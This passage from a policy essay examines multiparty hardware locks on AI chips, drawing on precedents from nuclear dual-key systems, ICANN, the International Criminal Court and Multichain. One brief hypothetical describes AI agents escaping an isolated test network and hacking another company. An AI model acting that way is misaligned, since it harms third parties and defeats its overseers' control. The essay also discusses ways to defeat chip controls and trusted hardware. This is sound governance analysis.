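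All these parts depend on the factory, which could leave out a sensor or add a hidden command. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie suggest putting cameras and staff from each bloc in the factory and locking the machines so that they make only the agreed design. Someone other than the manufacturer would test the processors. Chips would go to randomly chosen testing sites, and finished devices to randomly chosen customers, so that a saboteur could not steer a bad batch to an accomplice. Aarne and Petrie think even an imperfect version of these measures would make the factory harder to attack than the finished chips.

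### Evidence or prevention

A tamper-evident enclosure shows inspectors afterwards that somebody has opened it, while a tamper-responsive enclosure disables the chip during the attempt. *Technical Options* treats tamper evidence as sufficient when states only want proof of what chips have done, because a state that secretly breaks seals risks exposure. A lock on future use also needs tamper response, because a government that has decided to break the agreement openly does not care whether inspectors find broken seals.

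Evidence of tampering works best against projects that alter many chips. Suppose a state has altered 1,000 of the 100,000 chips in a data centre, and inspectors examine 300 at random. They have about a 95 per cent chance of examining at least one altered chip. If a skilled attacker can hide the traces half the time, the chance of finding evidence is still 78 per cent.

A forbidden training run needs many altered chips, but Aarne and Petrie point out that one may be enough to extract a powerful model. The same inspection would have a 0.3 per cent chance of finding a single altered chip. Seals that reveal tampering but don't prevent it are therefore a reasonable safeguard against forbidden training runs but a poor one against the theft of model weights, because the first theft does permanent damage.

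Ansari, who prefers reliable evidence of tampering to a search for perfect protection, adds that even a powerful state would find it uneconomic to open and alter thousands of chips one at a time. A back door added during design or manufacture is a more serious danger because it would affect a whole production run. A software flaw could spread just as widely without breaking any seals.

### The lock on nuclear weapons

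The permissive action link, which Sastry and colleagues cited as a precedent, was meant to separate possession of a weapon from the power to use it. By about 1960, the United States had placed nuclear weapons with its NATO allies in Europe, and American law required it to keep custody of them. The State Department was at first confident of that custody because the weapons stayed in bunkers under exclusive American control, according to a briefing on declassified documents reprinted in OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence*. But some newer weapons had to be ready for quick use, so the armed forces might not store them separately. Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy asked whether the United States had legally "lost possession" of the weapons on allied fighter-bombers, according to the same OpEdNews piece.

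President Kennedy stopped sending more nuclear weapons to the allies until plans for locks were under way, according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents. Officials wanted to prevent "an Ally Seizing a Weapon" or "a Psychotic Attempt to Fire One". On 6 June 1962, in *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160*, Kennedy committed the government to buying locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, whether American or allied forces held them.

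The congressional committee supported the decision but worried about fitting every type of weapon with locks that no one had experience of using, according to a hearing transcript from the National Security Archive. The government had asked for $23.3 million to develop and produce the locks. The National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the work the highest national priority in March 1963.

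The earliest links were little more than locks in a weapon's control and firing systems, according to doc.surf's *Permissive action link*. Later versions encrypt settings that the warhead needs to detonate properly. Some can also destroy the warhead, without a nuclear explosion, if someone defeats its other protections.

The link checks only whether the code is right, though it is often mistaken for a quorum of people. One person who knew the whole code could unlock the weapon. An army can divide the code between two officers, but it could also give both halves to one of them. Ansari compares multiparty control of training runs to the nuclear "two-person rule", but that rule is a procedure for staff, not a function of the link. Allies did not get a vote either. The Italian government wanted "control in the use" of any nuclear weapon on its territory, according to the National Security Archive,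 and a link that opened with an American code could not provide that.

The link is still a useful precedent because it let a state leave a weapon on foreign soil while keeping the power to release it. But AI chips would be harder to lock. A nuclear weapon has one purpose and is almost never used, so it can stay locked. An AI chip runs day and night, and permitted and forbidden jobs use the same multiplications. An ally's soldiers who seized a weapon might have had hours to defeat the lock before the Americans responded, while a state can study its own chips for years. Chips are easier to protect in one respect, since a thief needs only one bomb, but a state needs thousands of unlocked chips for a large training run.

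### How trusted hardware has fared

Many commercial processors already contain a trusted execution environment, a protected area that the machine's operator cannot read. It can sign statements about the software it has loaded. *TEE Anchor* (2026) reports that researchers published two practical attacks in 2025 that extracted secrets from such areas. Both required physical access to the machine, and a full fix requires changing the processor itself. If the stolen secret is the key that signs the statements, the machine's owner can forge the statements.

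*TEE Anchor* notes that machines in tightly guarded data centres are safer from these attacks. That reassures a bank renting computers from a cloud company, but in a dispute between states, the guards may work for the attacker. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to one widely used system, explains that its security model assumes whoever hosts the hardware won't physically attack it. *PAL*M* (2026), a design for proving facts about AI models, unrelated to nuclear locks, also leaves physical attacks out of scope. The published attacks therefore show that current commercial hardware cannot do the job of a flexHEG enclosure, but not that such an enclosure would fail.

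Other limits have eased. Ansari reported that protection on Nvidia's H100 did not yet extend across several chips. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips can encrypt the links between chips in one system and verify the whole arrangement, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). A frontier training run would still span many such systems.

Stronger enclosures exist for small cryptographic devices. When *Technical Options* appeared in April 2025, four products on sale had the top rating under FIPS 140, the American standard for such equipment. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, though an older IBM device had been broken. Even so, Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat the best enclosures, and say the cost per device is hard to estimate. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) adds that the current version of the standard was not written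 explicitly with state attackers in mind. It cites estimates that protection against them would take eighteen months to four years to develop.

Ansari rates off-switches inside AI chips as requiring R&D. In the most detailed design, thousands of small blocks each control an essential part of the chip and shut it down when the licence expires. An attacker would have to defeat many blocks, but Ansari doubts that the planned 40,000 transistors per block leave enough room for protection against physical attacks. Ansari gives attestation the same rating if it must resist a state that physically holds the chip.

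### How long the locks would take to arrive

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) explains that designers have to include security features before they send a chip's final design to the factory. *Technical Options* allows one to four years for manufacturers to add flexHEG hardware to all leading designs, then 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to stop being useful for frontier work, or 3.7 to 7.9 years in total. If manufacturers began in January 2027, the changeover would finish between September 2030 and the end of 2034. It would take longer if the world's stock of chips grew more slowly, because older chips would stay competitive for longer.

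The table compares this with the quicker routes that *Technical Options* describes.

| Where the lock goes | Time needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inside new chips | 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips | Needs the manufacturer's help and cannot protect existing chips |
| In hardware added to existing chips | 2 to 4 years if integration is easy | Easier to separate from the chip |
| In the chip's built-in control software | 2 to 4 years if integration is easy | Relies on the chip's existing physical security |
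| In software on the host computer | Fairly quick, with no figure given | Can help prove what ran, but the owner can run something else |

A quick system could provide evidence while engineers developed a stronger one, but governments would be unwise to rely on it to enforce a rival's veto. The slower systems may arrive too late. Ansari warns that these controls depend on a few companies making nearly all advanced chips, and that this concentration may weaken in about the time the hardware takes to develop and spread.

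*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues instead that adoption limits hardware governance more than technical feasibility does, and suggests subsidised trials in public services such as national health systems. Adoption may be the greater limit where the owner has little reason to attack the chips, but the estimates for resisting states suggest that the engineering is still a serious obstacle between rivals.

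### Chips without locks

A quorum cannot control a chip that lacks a guarantee processor. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify AI agreements, explains that an agreement has to verify all computing power above the amount that makes a violation possible. The survey covers specialised AI chips but leaves open whether gaming chips and ordinary processors could also be used to break an agreement.

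If each chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second, a state training a model with 10^26 operations, Belfield's threshold, would need about 29 days with 100,000 hidden chips, about ten months with 10,000 and nearly eight years with 1,000. Rivals would therefore need to find only large hidden stocks. But a small stock could still run a stolen model or train it further, and better algorithms would reduce the number of chips needed for training.

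Aarne and Petrie propose taking a census of existing AI chips based on manufacturers' records, then recalling some of them to add flexHEG hardware. They expect the coverage to be good, because a fairly small number of multinational companies own most of the chips, but not perfect, because a government could make companies under its control falsify their records. They would probably exempt gaming chips, because they think intelligence agencies would notice anyone collecting enough of them for a large project.

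Hidden chips can be spread across several sites. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns) across several continents at ordinary internet speeds. It is unclear whether this method can scale to the largest models. A signature also could not stop a state that makes its own chips from gradually going back to chips without locks.

### When one state escapes

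A state might instead learn how to unlock its governed chips in secret. Suppose five governments have a million chips each, and every rule change needs all five signatures. Government A finds a flaw and uses it to unlock its own million. When the other four find out, a repair is little help because A will not install it. They want to relax the rules on their own chips to keep up, but A refuses to sign, so their four million chips remain restricted.

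Aarne and Petrie think the mere possibility of such an escape could make binding rules unacceptable to important states. A 4-of-5 rule would take away A's veto, but every other government would also lose the protection of its own veto.

Another solution would be for all five governments to sign an emergency release in advance. The chips would accept the release fourteen days after any one government signed a notice invoking it. They would also need proof that the notice was public, or a government could use the release to free its own chips in secret. No government could then escape the rules and leave the others bound by them, but any government could end the agreement at two weeks' notice. The binding rules would then work much like inspection without shared keys.

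### Acts that nobody submits

Signatories can refuse only the jobs they are asked to approve, so the chips have to detect which jobs need approval. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* points out that nuclear inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, but inspectors at a data centre would find no physical trace that separates permitted from prohibited computation. A guarantee processor would have more information than an inspector, but it still could not detect what people do with the results. Aarne and Petrie give the example of a chip that controls a drone. It would be hard for the chip to determine that it was controlling a drone, let alone whether the drone was carrying parcels or bombs.

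*Technical Options* suggests that a language model running on secure hardware could review a job's records without revealing them to anyone outside. This might catch some disguised training runs. But an owner who did not fear detection could keep adjusting a forbidden job until the model accepted it.

The act may also come from an AI system rather than its owner. Suppose a developer tests its AI agents' hacking skills on a network it believes is isolated, and the agents escape and break into another company's computers.

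Nobody would ask a quorum that approves training runs to approve the break-in. The signatories could stop the chips by refusing to renew a weekly licence, but only after they found out. Preventing such acts would require controls on what the agents could reach, such as a network connection that opens only for approved destinations.

### Hardware from both sides

Rivals could make a hidden flaw less likely by building the hardware together. Aarne and Petrie suggest paired guarantee processors, one from each bloc, that would lock the chip if their outputs differed. This blocks a back door in either processor, but also lets each bloc stop the other's chips by making its own processor give a different output. *Technical Options* notes the risk of sabotage and also describes three processors that decide by majority vote. With only two blocs, one would have to supply two of the three processors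 unless a neutral country made the third.

Aarne and Petrie also suggest that each bloc design the enclosures for the other's chips, which would give each a strong reason to make a seal that its rival cannot open. They advise against doing this with guarantee processors, because a bloc could hide a flaw in the licence system and use it to restrict its rival's chips. They lean towards joint design for physical defences, because experts can check the logic of a finished chip or program more easily than a finished seal.

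*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) explores how to monitor the data entering and leaving a group of AI chips without a processor that both sides must trust. Such monitoring could help rivals detect a violation, but they would still need a lock to prevent one.

### Finding out in time

A state may eventually defeat any lock, so the other governments need to find out soon enough to respond. Aarne and Petrie propose keeping a register of chips and inspecting a random selection. Each device would record when it was switched off, and its owner would have to explain the gaps, because somebody might have opened it during them. Cameras could monitor the racks between inspections. Chips could also prove roughly where they are by answering signals from trusted servers, since a reply cannot travel faster than light. Ansari rates the software version of this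 location check as near-term and cites an estimate that it would cost less than $1 million over several years.

Nuclear inspections offer some encouragement. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failures in the strongest widely used systems, although they had faced only a few known attempts at serious cheating. An earlier system focused on sites that states had declared and repeatedly missed secret ones. After Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon despite inspections, governments strengthened inspections considerably. AI inspectors who checked only registered data centres could also miss secret ones, and they would have no radioactive traces to help find them.

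Baker recommends starting with a limited system that governments can expand quickly, as they did with nuclear inspections. How often inspectors need to visit depends on the act they are trying to catch. If 100,000 unlocked chips can finish a forbidden training run in 29 days, monthly visits could miss the whole run. If inspectors found the tampering after a week, about three-quarters of the run would remain. Other states could then threaten sanctions, cut off supplies of new chips or abandon the limits themselves. None of these responses would recover stolen model weights, even if inspectors discovered the theft the next day.

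## Do shared keys survive political pressure?

A government that can't break the lock on its chips can still coerce a signatory with threats, arrests or sanctions, or seize the machines that sign. It can also offer something unrelated, such as a trade deal, in return for a signature, or leave the scheme. Nobody has built a quorum for AI, so the evidence comes from nuclear weapons, internet governance, cryptocurrency and an international court. Most of the nuclear cases involve allies, who had far more reason to trust each other than the United States and China do.

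### Coercing a signatory

On 28 February 2022, four days after Russia's full-scale invasion began, Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, wrote to ICANN, which manages the internet's root key. He asked it to revoke Russia's top-level domains, including .ru, and shut down the root servers in Russia, which direct computers to those domains. Göran Marby, ICANN's chief executive, refused two days later, writing that no agreed policy allowed ICANN to disconnect a country's domain on its own initiative and that it had to remain neutral.

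ICANN stayed neutral when Ukraine appealed to it, but Ukraine had no power to force it to act. The US government does have power over ICANN, which is a Californian company, but did not order it to act. ICANN's refusal also suggests a problem with Buterin's proposal to let three international bodies stop the world's AI chips by withholding a weekly signature. An organisation chosen for its neutrality may be so used to keeping things running that it keeps signing through a real emergency.

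The International Criminal Court has faced much harder pressure. On 6 February 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14203, which named the chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, and authorised sanctions on people involved in the court's investigations of Americans and of allies such as Israel. Anyone who gave a sanctioned person money, goods or technological support risked sanctions too, so the order could affect Khan through his suppliers even though the United States has never joined the court.

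In May 2025, the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton, a Swiss provider. Microsoft says that it never stopped or suspended its services to the court itself, and that it was in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the sanctioned official's disconnection. Its statement does not make clear who disconnected him.

The court kept working, and during 2025 it did not withdraw the arrest warrants for Israeli leaders that had prompted the order. But the order exposed the court's dependence on suppliers from a single country. In October 2025, the German newspaper *Handelsblatt* reported that the court would replace Microsoft's office software with an open-source German package.

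Suppose such a body held one of the three keys in Buterin's scheme. A state whose sanctions disabled the body's signing office for long enough would stop every industrial AI chip in the world, because the chips need all three signatures. Under a 2-of-3 rule, the chips could keep running on the other two. A body that holds a key would therefore need staff, banks, communications and signing devices that no single government could cut off.

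### Seizing the equipment

Multichain ran bridges that moved cryptocurrency between blockchains. It used threshold signing, with the key shares stored on several computers. According to the company's statement of 14 July 2023, Chinese police took its chief executive, known as Zhaojun, from his home on 21 May and seized his computers, phones and hardware wallets.

The other staff then discovered that all the computers holding key shares ran under Zhaojun's personal cloud account, which they could no longer access. On 6 and 7 July, somebody moved about $125 million of users' assets without explanation. The company shut down a week later, saying it had neither the information nor the money to continue. Nobody has publicly established who moved the funds.

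Multichain's staff lost access to every key share after one arrest, even though the shares were on separate machines and the mathematics of threshold signing did not fail. Five governments could make the same mistake by renting their signing computers from one cloud company. The case is weaker evidence about keys that governments keep in their own safes, since a foreign police force would have to enter a guarded building to take them.

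On the night of 15 July 2016, part of the Turkish military tried to overthrow the government. Independent analysts estimated that the United States was keeping about fifty nuclear bombs under guard at Incirlik, a Turkish air base, though Washington does not confirm where it stores such weapons. Tanker aircraft from the base refuelled rebel planes in the air. Turkish authorities then closed the airspace, cut the base's mains electricity for about a week and arrested its Turkish commander.

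American troops kept control of the vaults, and there is no public evidence that anyone tried to open them, so the case did not test the weapons' coded locks. It did show how much a host can control without touching a vault. The Americans depended on generators for power and on Turkish permission to fly anything in or out. A foreign inspector or signing office inside another country's data centre would be just as dependent on its host and would have no armed garrison.

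### Two keys for sixty missiles

The closest precedent for keys shared between two governments is the Thor missile, which could reach the Soviet Union from eastern England. Under the UK Government's *Exchange of Notes* (1958) with the United States, Britain would own and operate the missiles, while the United States kept ownership, custody and control of the nuclear warheads. Launching the missiles would be "a matter for joint decision by the two Governments".

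According to *The Other Other Missiles of October* (Twigge and Scott, 2000), a British officer's key started the launch sequence and an American officer's key armed the warhead. Each officer took orders from his own country's headquarters. The arrangement was in effect a 2-of-2 quorum, although the two governments were close allies and wanted the missiles to be usable.

The most important safeguard was the original plan to store the warheads separately, so that a British crew that got hold of both keys would have had nothing to arm. The plan was dropped before all sixty missiles had been in service for long. Separate storage would have meant taking between 24 and 57 hours to prepare a missile, compared with 15 minutes if the warhead was already fitted, and British intelligence expected only about 24 hours' warning of a heavy Soviet attack. The Royal Air Force wanted the warheads fitted, and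 an American senator threatened to complain to Congress about the delay.

In May 1960, the warheads went onto the missiles, although the Pentagon had assured Congress that it would keep the two apart. The US secretary of state was bluntly warned that America could hardly claim exclusive custody of the warheads when its only real control was one of the firing keys. An AI quorum could weaken in the same way. A data centre that had lost a week waiting for a signature would have a good case for storing spare approvals on site.

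The dual key was also less secure than it looked. In 1960, a British officer accidentally armed a missile by leaning on the American keyway, and the manufacturer had to correct the fault in all of them. Another officer told Twigge and Scott that inventing ways around the dual key was "a game we all played", apparently to find weaknesses rather than exploit them. The missiles never received permissive action links, so British crews might have been able to arm them alone. The Americans almost certainly could not have launched without the British, because only one American took part in each launch. The British had the advantage because they had more people around the equipment, and a state that hosts AI chips would have a similar advantage.

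During the Cuban missile crisis, the head of Britain's Bomber Command put 59 of the 60 missiles at fifteen minutes' readiness, apparently without consulting the American authorities, though he knew that American officers at the bases would notice and report it. The two keys were needed only for the launch. Similarly, if a quorum is required only to start a training run, a government could assemble the chips, data and code without approval and wait.

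### Trading signatures

On 26 October 1962, the day before that alert, Prime Minister Harold Macmillan offered to immobilise the Thors under United Nations supervision, to help the Soviet leaders save face in the negotiations over Cuba. President Kennedy promised to consider the idea, but Twigge and Scott found no sign that he was interested. Britain had already decided in July to retire the missiles, so it would have given up little. Macmillan was willing to bargain with the missiles even though they had nothing to do with Cuba.

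American export licences for AI chips provide more recent evidence. In April 2025, the US government required Nvidia to get a licence before selling its H20 chip to China, on security grounds. In July, it said it would grant the licences, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked the decision to a deal over Chinese rare-earth minerals. In August, Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from the sales.

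An export licence is one government's decision, so no quorum was involved here. But within four months of imposing the restriction, one of the two leading AI powers was treating a security permission as something it could trade for minerals and money. A signature that let a rival train its most advanced model would probably be worth much more.

No chip can detect whether a government signed because it judged the action safe or in exchange for a concession. Governments could require a written technical reason for every refusal and let independent experts publish a reply. A government that objected to the safety tests in March and approved the same tests in April, just after signing a trade deal, would at least have to explain the change. This requirement would embarrass some governments more than others, and it would not address cases where a signatory traded its approval without first refusing.

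### Leaving the scheme

Some states have followed the withdrawal rules when leaving arms treaties, while others have not. On 13 December 2001, the United States gave six months' notice that it was leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defences against nuclear missiles. It left on 13 June 2002. Russia disagreed with the decision but had time to prepare.

North Korea gave much less warning. In December 2002, it removed the seals and cameras that international inspectors had placed at its Yongbyon nuclear site, then expelled the inspectors. On 10 January 2003, it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty the next day. The treaty requires three months' notice, but North Korea argued that it had served nearly all of that notice before suspending an earlier withdrawal in 1993. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) notes that the United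 Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006.

The seals served their purpose, because breaking them alerted other governments at once and left almost four years to respond before the test. Those governments tried negotiation but did not prevent it. The legal dispute over the notice period had no effect on the reactor.

A lock would have made a difference if the reactor had needed a foreign signature to run. An AI chip with such a lock would still need signatures whatever its government announced, so a government that wanted to leave would have to defeat the locks or replace the chips.

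### The fleet that never sailed

The Multilateral Force was an American plan from the early 1960s to share control of nuclear missiles with European allies. The US State Department's *Instructions for the Permanent Representative to the North Atlantic Council (Finletter)* said the allies would jointly own, finance, control and crew the force. It would be at sea, partly to avoid political disputes about putting missiles on anyone's land. *Details Of Nuclear Force Proposals*, a March 1963 press report in Papers Past, described about 200 missiles on 25 or more ships, with the Europeans paying more than half the cost. Any participant could veto an order to fire.

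The allies mainly disagreed about the American veto. If Washington kept it, the Europeans would be paying for missiles they could never use without American consent, and America already had thousands of its own. If Washington gave it up, West Germany and others might be able to start a nuclear war without the United States. An American memorandum published by the National Security Archive presented the veto as insurance for the Europeans, because it would keep the United States involved in Europe. It also suggested that members could decide other matters without a unanimous vote, and might even reconsider the unanimity rule as they gained experience.

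That possibility made the plan harder to define. Time's *NATO Facts Without Flowers* reported that the United States would keep its veto "initially". Britain's defence minister, Denis Healey, told American officials that the allies who insisted on having the weapons in Europe generally hoped the United States would eventually give up its veto, according to another document from the National Security Archive. His predecessor, Peter Thorneycroft, had told Parliament in June 1964 that Britain had not committed to the project and assumed that an American veto would apply (Hansard (1964)).

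A note to Bundy's *Memorandum for the Record* describes Kennedy as "deeply worried" in February 1963 that the project might collapse and discredit the United States. Eight countries joined a working group, but *Time* found only West Germany and Italy clearly enthusiastic. In December 1964, President Johnson told his officials to stop pressing the allies, and the plan faded away. The practical side had gone better, with sailors from several NATO countries serving together on an American destroyer for about eighteen months to show that mixed crews could run a warship.

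The analogy with AI is limited because the members wanted a credible threat to fire, while a quorum for AI is meant to make some actions less likely. The dispute over the veto is still relevant, because governments that agree on today's quorum will ask who can change it later, and a vague answer may only postpone the argument.

### Would Washington and Beijing accept keys?

The United States has been very reluctant to let even its closest ally restrain American forces. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2005) show that in December 1950 President Truman assured the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, that he would not use the atomic bomb without consulting London unless the United States was under attack. Attlee asked for the promise in writing, and Truman refused. When Eisenhower took office in 1953, he declined to renew the promise.

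Britain obtained a public promise that the use of American bases on its soil would be a joint decision, but only "in the light of the circumstances prevailing at the time". The Murphy–Dean agreement of June 1958 then set out who would consult whom before a nuclear attack from Britain. Later leaders repeatedly reaffirmed it, according to *A matter of joint decision*, a history of the agreement. The United States refused to give Britain a veto over American nuclear forces, and it kept the understandings secret partly so that other allies would not ask for similar ones.

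Such promises do not guarantee a say in the decision. Kennedy had assured Macmillan that he would speak to him before doing anything drastic over Cuba. On 27 October 1962, the head of the Foreign Office advised that this "does not mean that we shall be consulted", because Kennedy would already have decided by the time he called.

Britain got a physical key only for Thor, where it owned the missiles and bore most of the cost. In 1983, a member of the House of Lords asked what a similar "finger on the safety catch" would cost for the American cruise missiles due to arrive that year. A minister replied with an estimate of what Britain would have to pay to provide 160 missiles itself (Hansard (1983)). The cruise missiles came without a British key. This suggests the United States might accept a foreign key on equipment it supplies to others or builds jointly long before it accepts one on its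 own data centres.

China has objected to a foreign chip on the mere suspicion that it could be shut down from abroad. On 31 July 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20 chip. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips and American experts' claims that the technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It published no technical evidence of a backdoor.

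On 5 August, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that its chips had no kill switches and should never have them, because hackers and hostile states could exploit a built-in control. He cited the Clipper chip, a 1993 US plan to encrypt telephone calls while two government agencies each kept half of every decryption key. The government abandoned the plan after researchers found flaws in the chip and few people bought it.

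A quorum would answer part of Reber's objection, since a hacker would need several governments' keys instead of one company's, but a flaw in the lock itself would still be a danger. Beijing's complaint would be easier to meet if the design was public and American chips responded to a Chinese key in return. The commentary on *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* goes further and suggests that the two countries could install mutual kill switches, so that either could permanently shut off the other's large groups of chips. This would strongly deter cheating, but a false alarm or a stolen key could destroy hardware worth many billions of dollars.

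American legislation has so far been much more modest. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require exported advanced chips to include location verification. Congress had not passed it by the end of that year. In December 2025, Nvidia said it had built optional location software for its customers. Neither the bill nor the software would give China a key to American chips, and this one-sidedness helps explain the Chinese regulator's reaction.

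On 25 September 2026, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November, Axios reported. China's statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary, and none of these measures lets a foreign government stop a training run. The incident channel could still be a useful start, because governments that shared keys would need a quick way to ask each other about a suspicious request.

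### When a state expects to lose

Critics of shared keys can accept that the locks would work in ordinary times and still expect them to fail in a crisis, when they matter most. A government that thinks a rival is about to gain permanent military superiority will order its engineers to break every seal in the country, whatever it has signed. A government that thinks it is about to win may do the same. The MIRI Technical Governance Team concedes that a state might rush to build superintelligence if it believed it could succeed before others could stop it, and that the others might then abandon the agreement and race too.

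The two-bloc model in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* supports this objection if one assumption changes. Aarne and Petrie find that cheating is worthwhile only above a 74 per cent chance of winning, but they assume that staying in the agreement preserves the balance of power, which they value at 1. If a state's rival is overtaking it within the rules, staying might be worth only 0.3, which is still better than losing a race outright. With victory still worth 1.5 and a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, the threshold falls to 22 per cent (0.3 ÷ (1.5 × 0.9)), and few locks or inspectors could be relied on to keep the state's chances that low.

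Reputation is unlikely to restrain a state that expects to dominate the world, because it has less reason to care what its trading partners think. Finke considers an agreement whose members cannot halt each other's work, and concludes that they would comply mainly to protect their reputations. He adds that a good reputation is most valuable when states with and without advanced AI still gain from trading with each other, and that it is uncertain whether they will.

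Defenders of shared keys reply that a lock can be worth having even if a determined state will eventually break it, because breaking it takes time. In a hypothetical case where a government has to open 100,000 sealed chips one at a time, at two hours per chip, 200 technicians working ten hours a day would need 100 days. A forbidden 29-day training run would then finish after more than four months, whereas without the locks it could have started immediately. A software flaw that opened all the chips at once would eliminate the delay.

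The breach would also be hard to hide from monthly inspections or from signatories who noticed that thousands of chips had stopped reporting. The nuclear inspection systems in Baker's review detected violations including the development of a banned type of missile. Under the MIRI team's proposal, members could demand an inspection within 24 hours, then escalate from sanctions to cyberattacks and finally to seizing or disabling the hardware.

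North Korea is a counterexample, because it built the bomb even though everyone saw the breach. Delay and visibility help only if other governments are willing to use them, and an AI project may give them months to act where North Korea gave them years. Publicity can also make matters worse, because a visible breach gives other states a reason to start racing if they can't stop the project. The reply is persuasive for a government that is tempted to cheat, but weak for one that is desperate.

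An agreement should therefore try to keep its members from becoming desperate. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the leader share its best models in a protected form. Other states could run a model privately on their own governed chips but could not copy its weights, and the leader could not take it back. If this raised the value of staying in the agreement from 0.3 to 0.6, a lagging state would need a 44 per cent chance of winning before cheating became worthwhile. The leader would give up part of its advantage, so it would have to believe that the alternative was worse.

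They also consider how an agreement might survive a smaller breach. If other governments discovered a secret data centre, they would wonder how many more there were. The offender could rebuild trust by accepting more intrusive inspections for a time. This seems plausible while the offender has gained little, but much less plausible once it is clearly ahead.

### Protecting signatories from coercion

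A government could split its key into three shares, keep one in the capital and one in each of two embassies, and require any two to sign. A general who seized the capital would have only one share, and so would a host government that raided an embassy. After a coup, the loyal government would need the shares from both embassies to sign, and the telephones might be cut off. Keeping shares abroad protects against a coup but not against the government itself, which can recall its diplomats or threaten their families at home.

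Officials could also have a way to signal that someone is forcing them to sign. The signing device might accept two codes. The ordinary code would attach a block of random data to the signature, and the duress code would attach an encrypted warning of the same length that only the other signatories could read. The person making the threat would see a valid signature either way. If the chips waited a day before acting on any approval, the other governments could cancel it in that time.

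A duress code would help an honest official who is being threatened. It would not help when the official's own government wants the dangerous action, because its officers would use the ordinary code. A government that regretted an approval could also claim that its officer had acted under duress.

With fixed terms, a government would need longer to replace independent officials with obedient ones. Judges of the International Criminal Court serve a single nine-year term, so no government can reward them with reappointment. If five officials in one country each hold a share of its key and one retires every year, a new leader could appoint a majority in three years, or in five years if there are nine officials. But long terms also make careless or corrupt officials hard to remove, and the sanctions on the court show that job security does not protect officials' bank accounts.

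The length of the exit notice depends on what governments fear most. Finke recommends four months, based on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement acquires enough chips to catch up and starts building a data centre. The fastest large data centre so far took about four months to build, so members that gave notice when construction began would be free to compete by the time it was finished. Four months would be shorter than most notice periods, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements. The recommendation assumes that members could not reliably predict or prevent the construction.

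MIRI's draft treaty focuses more on the risk of a member leaving. It requires twelve months' notice, during which the departing state must hand over its large groups of AI chips and its advanced chip-making equipment to approved control or make them permanently unusable. After it leaves, the other members can still act against it if it tries to build superintelligence. The commentary acknowledges that these conditions go beyond any readily found in earlier treaties.

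Such strict terms could defeat their own purpose, because a government that must surrender its chips to leave lawfully has a strong incentive to stay in name and cheat in secret. Finke argues more generally that members are more likely to violate an agreement that leaves them too little sovereignty. A shorter notice period and milder conditions would let more states leave, but would also give them less reason to hide that they were leaving.

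However long the notice period is, a government's withdrawal should take effect in the chips as well as on paper when it ends. If every member must sign each update, a departing government could refuse to sign the one that removes its key. Before the scheme begins, the members could prevent this by signing one update for each possible departure. Each update would activate only after the departing government's signed notice had been public for the agreed period. That government would lose its veto over the others on the day it left, and it could not delay this by refusing to sign.
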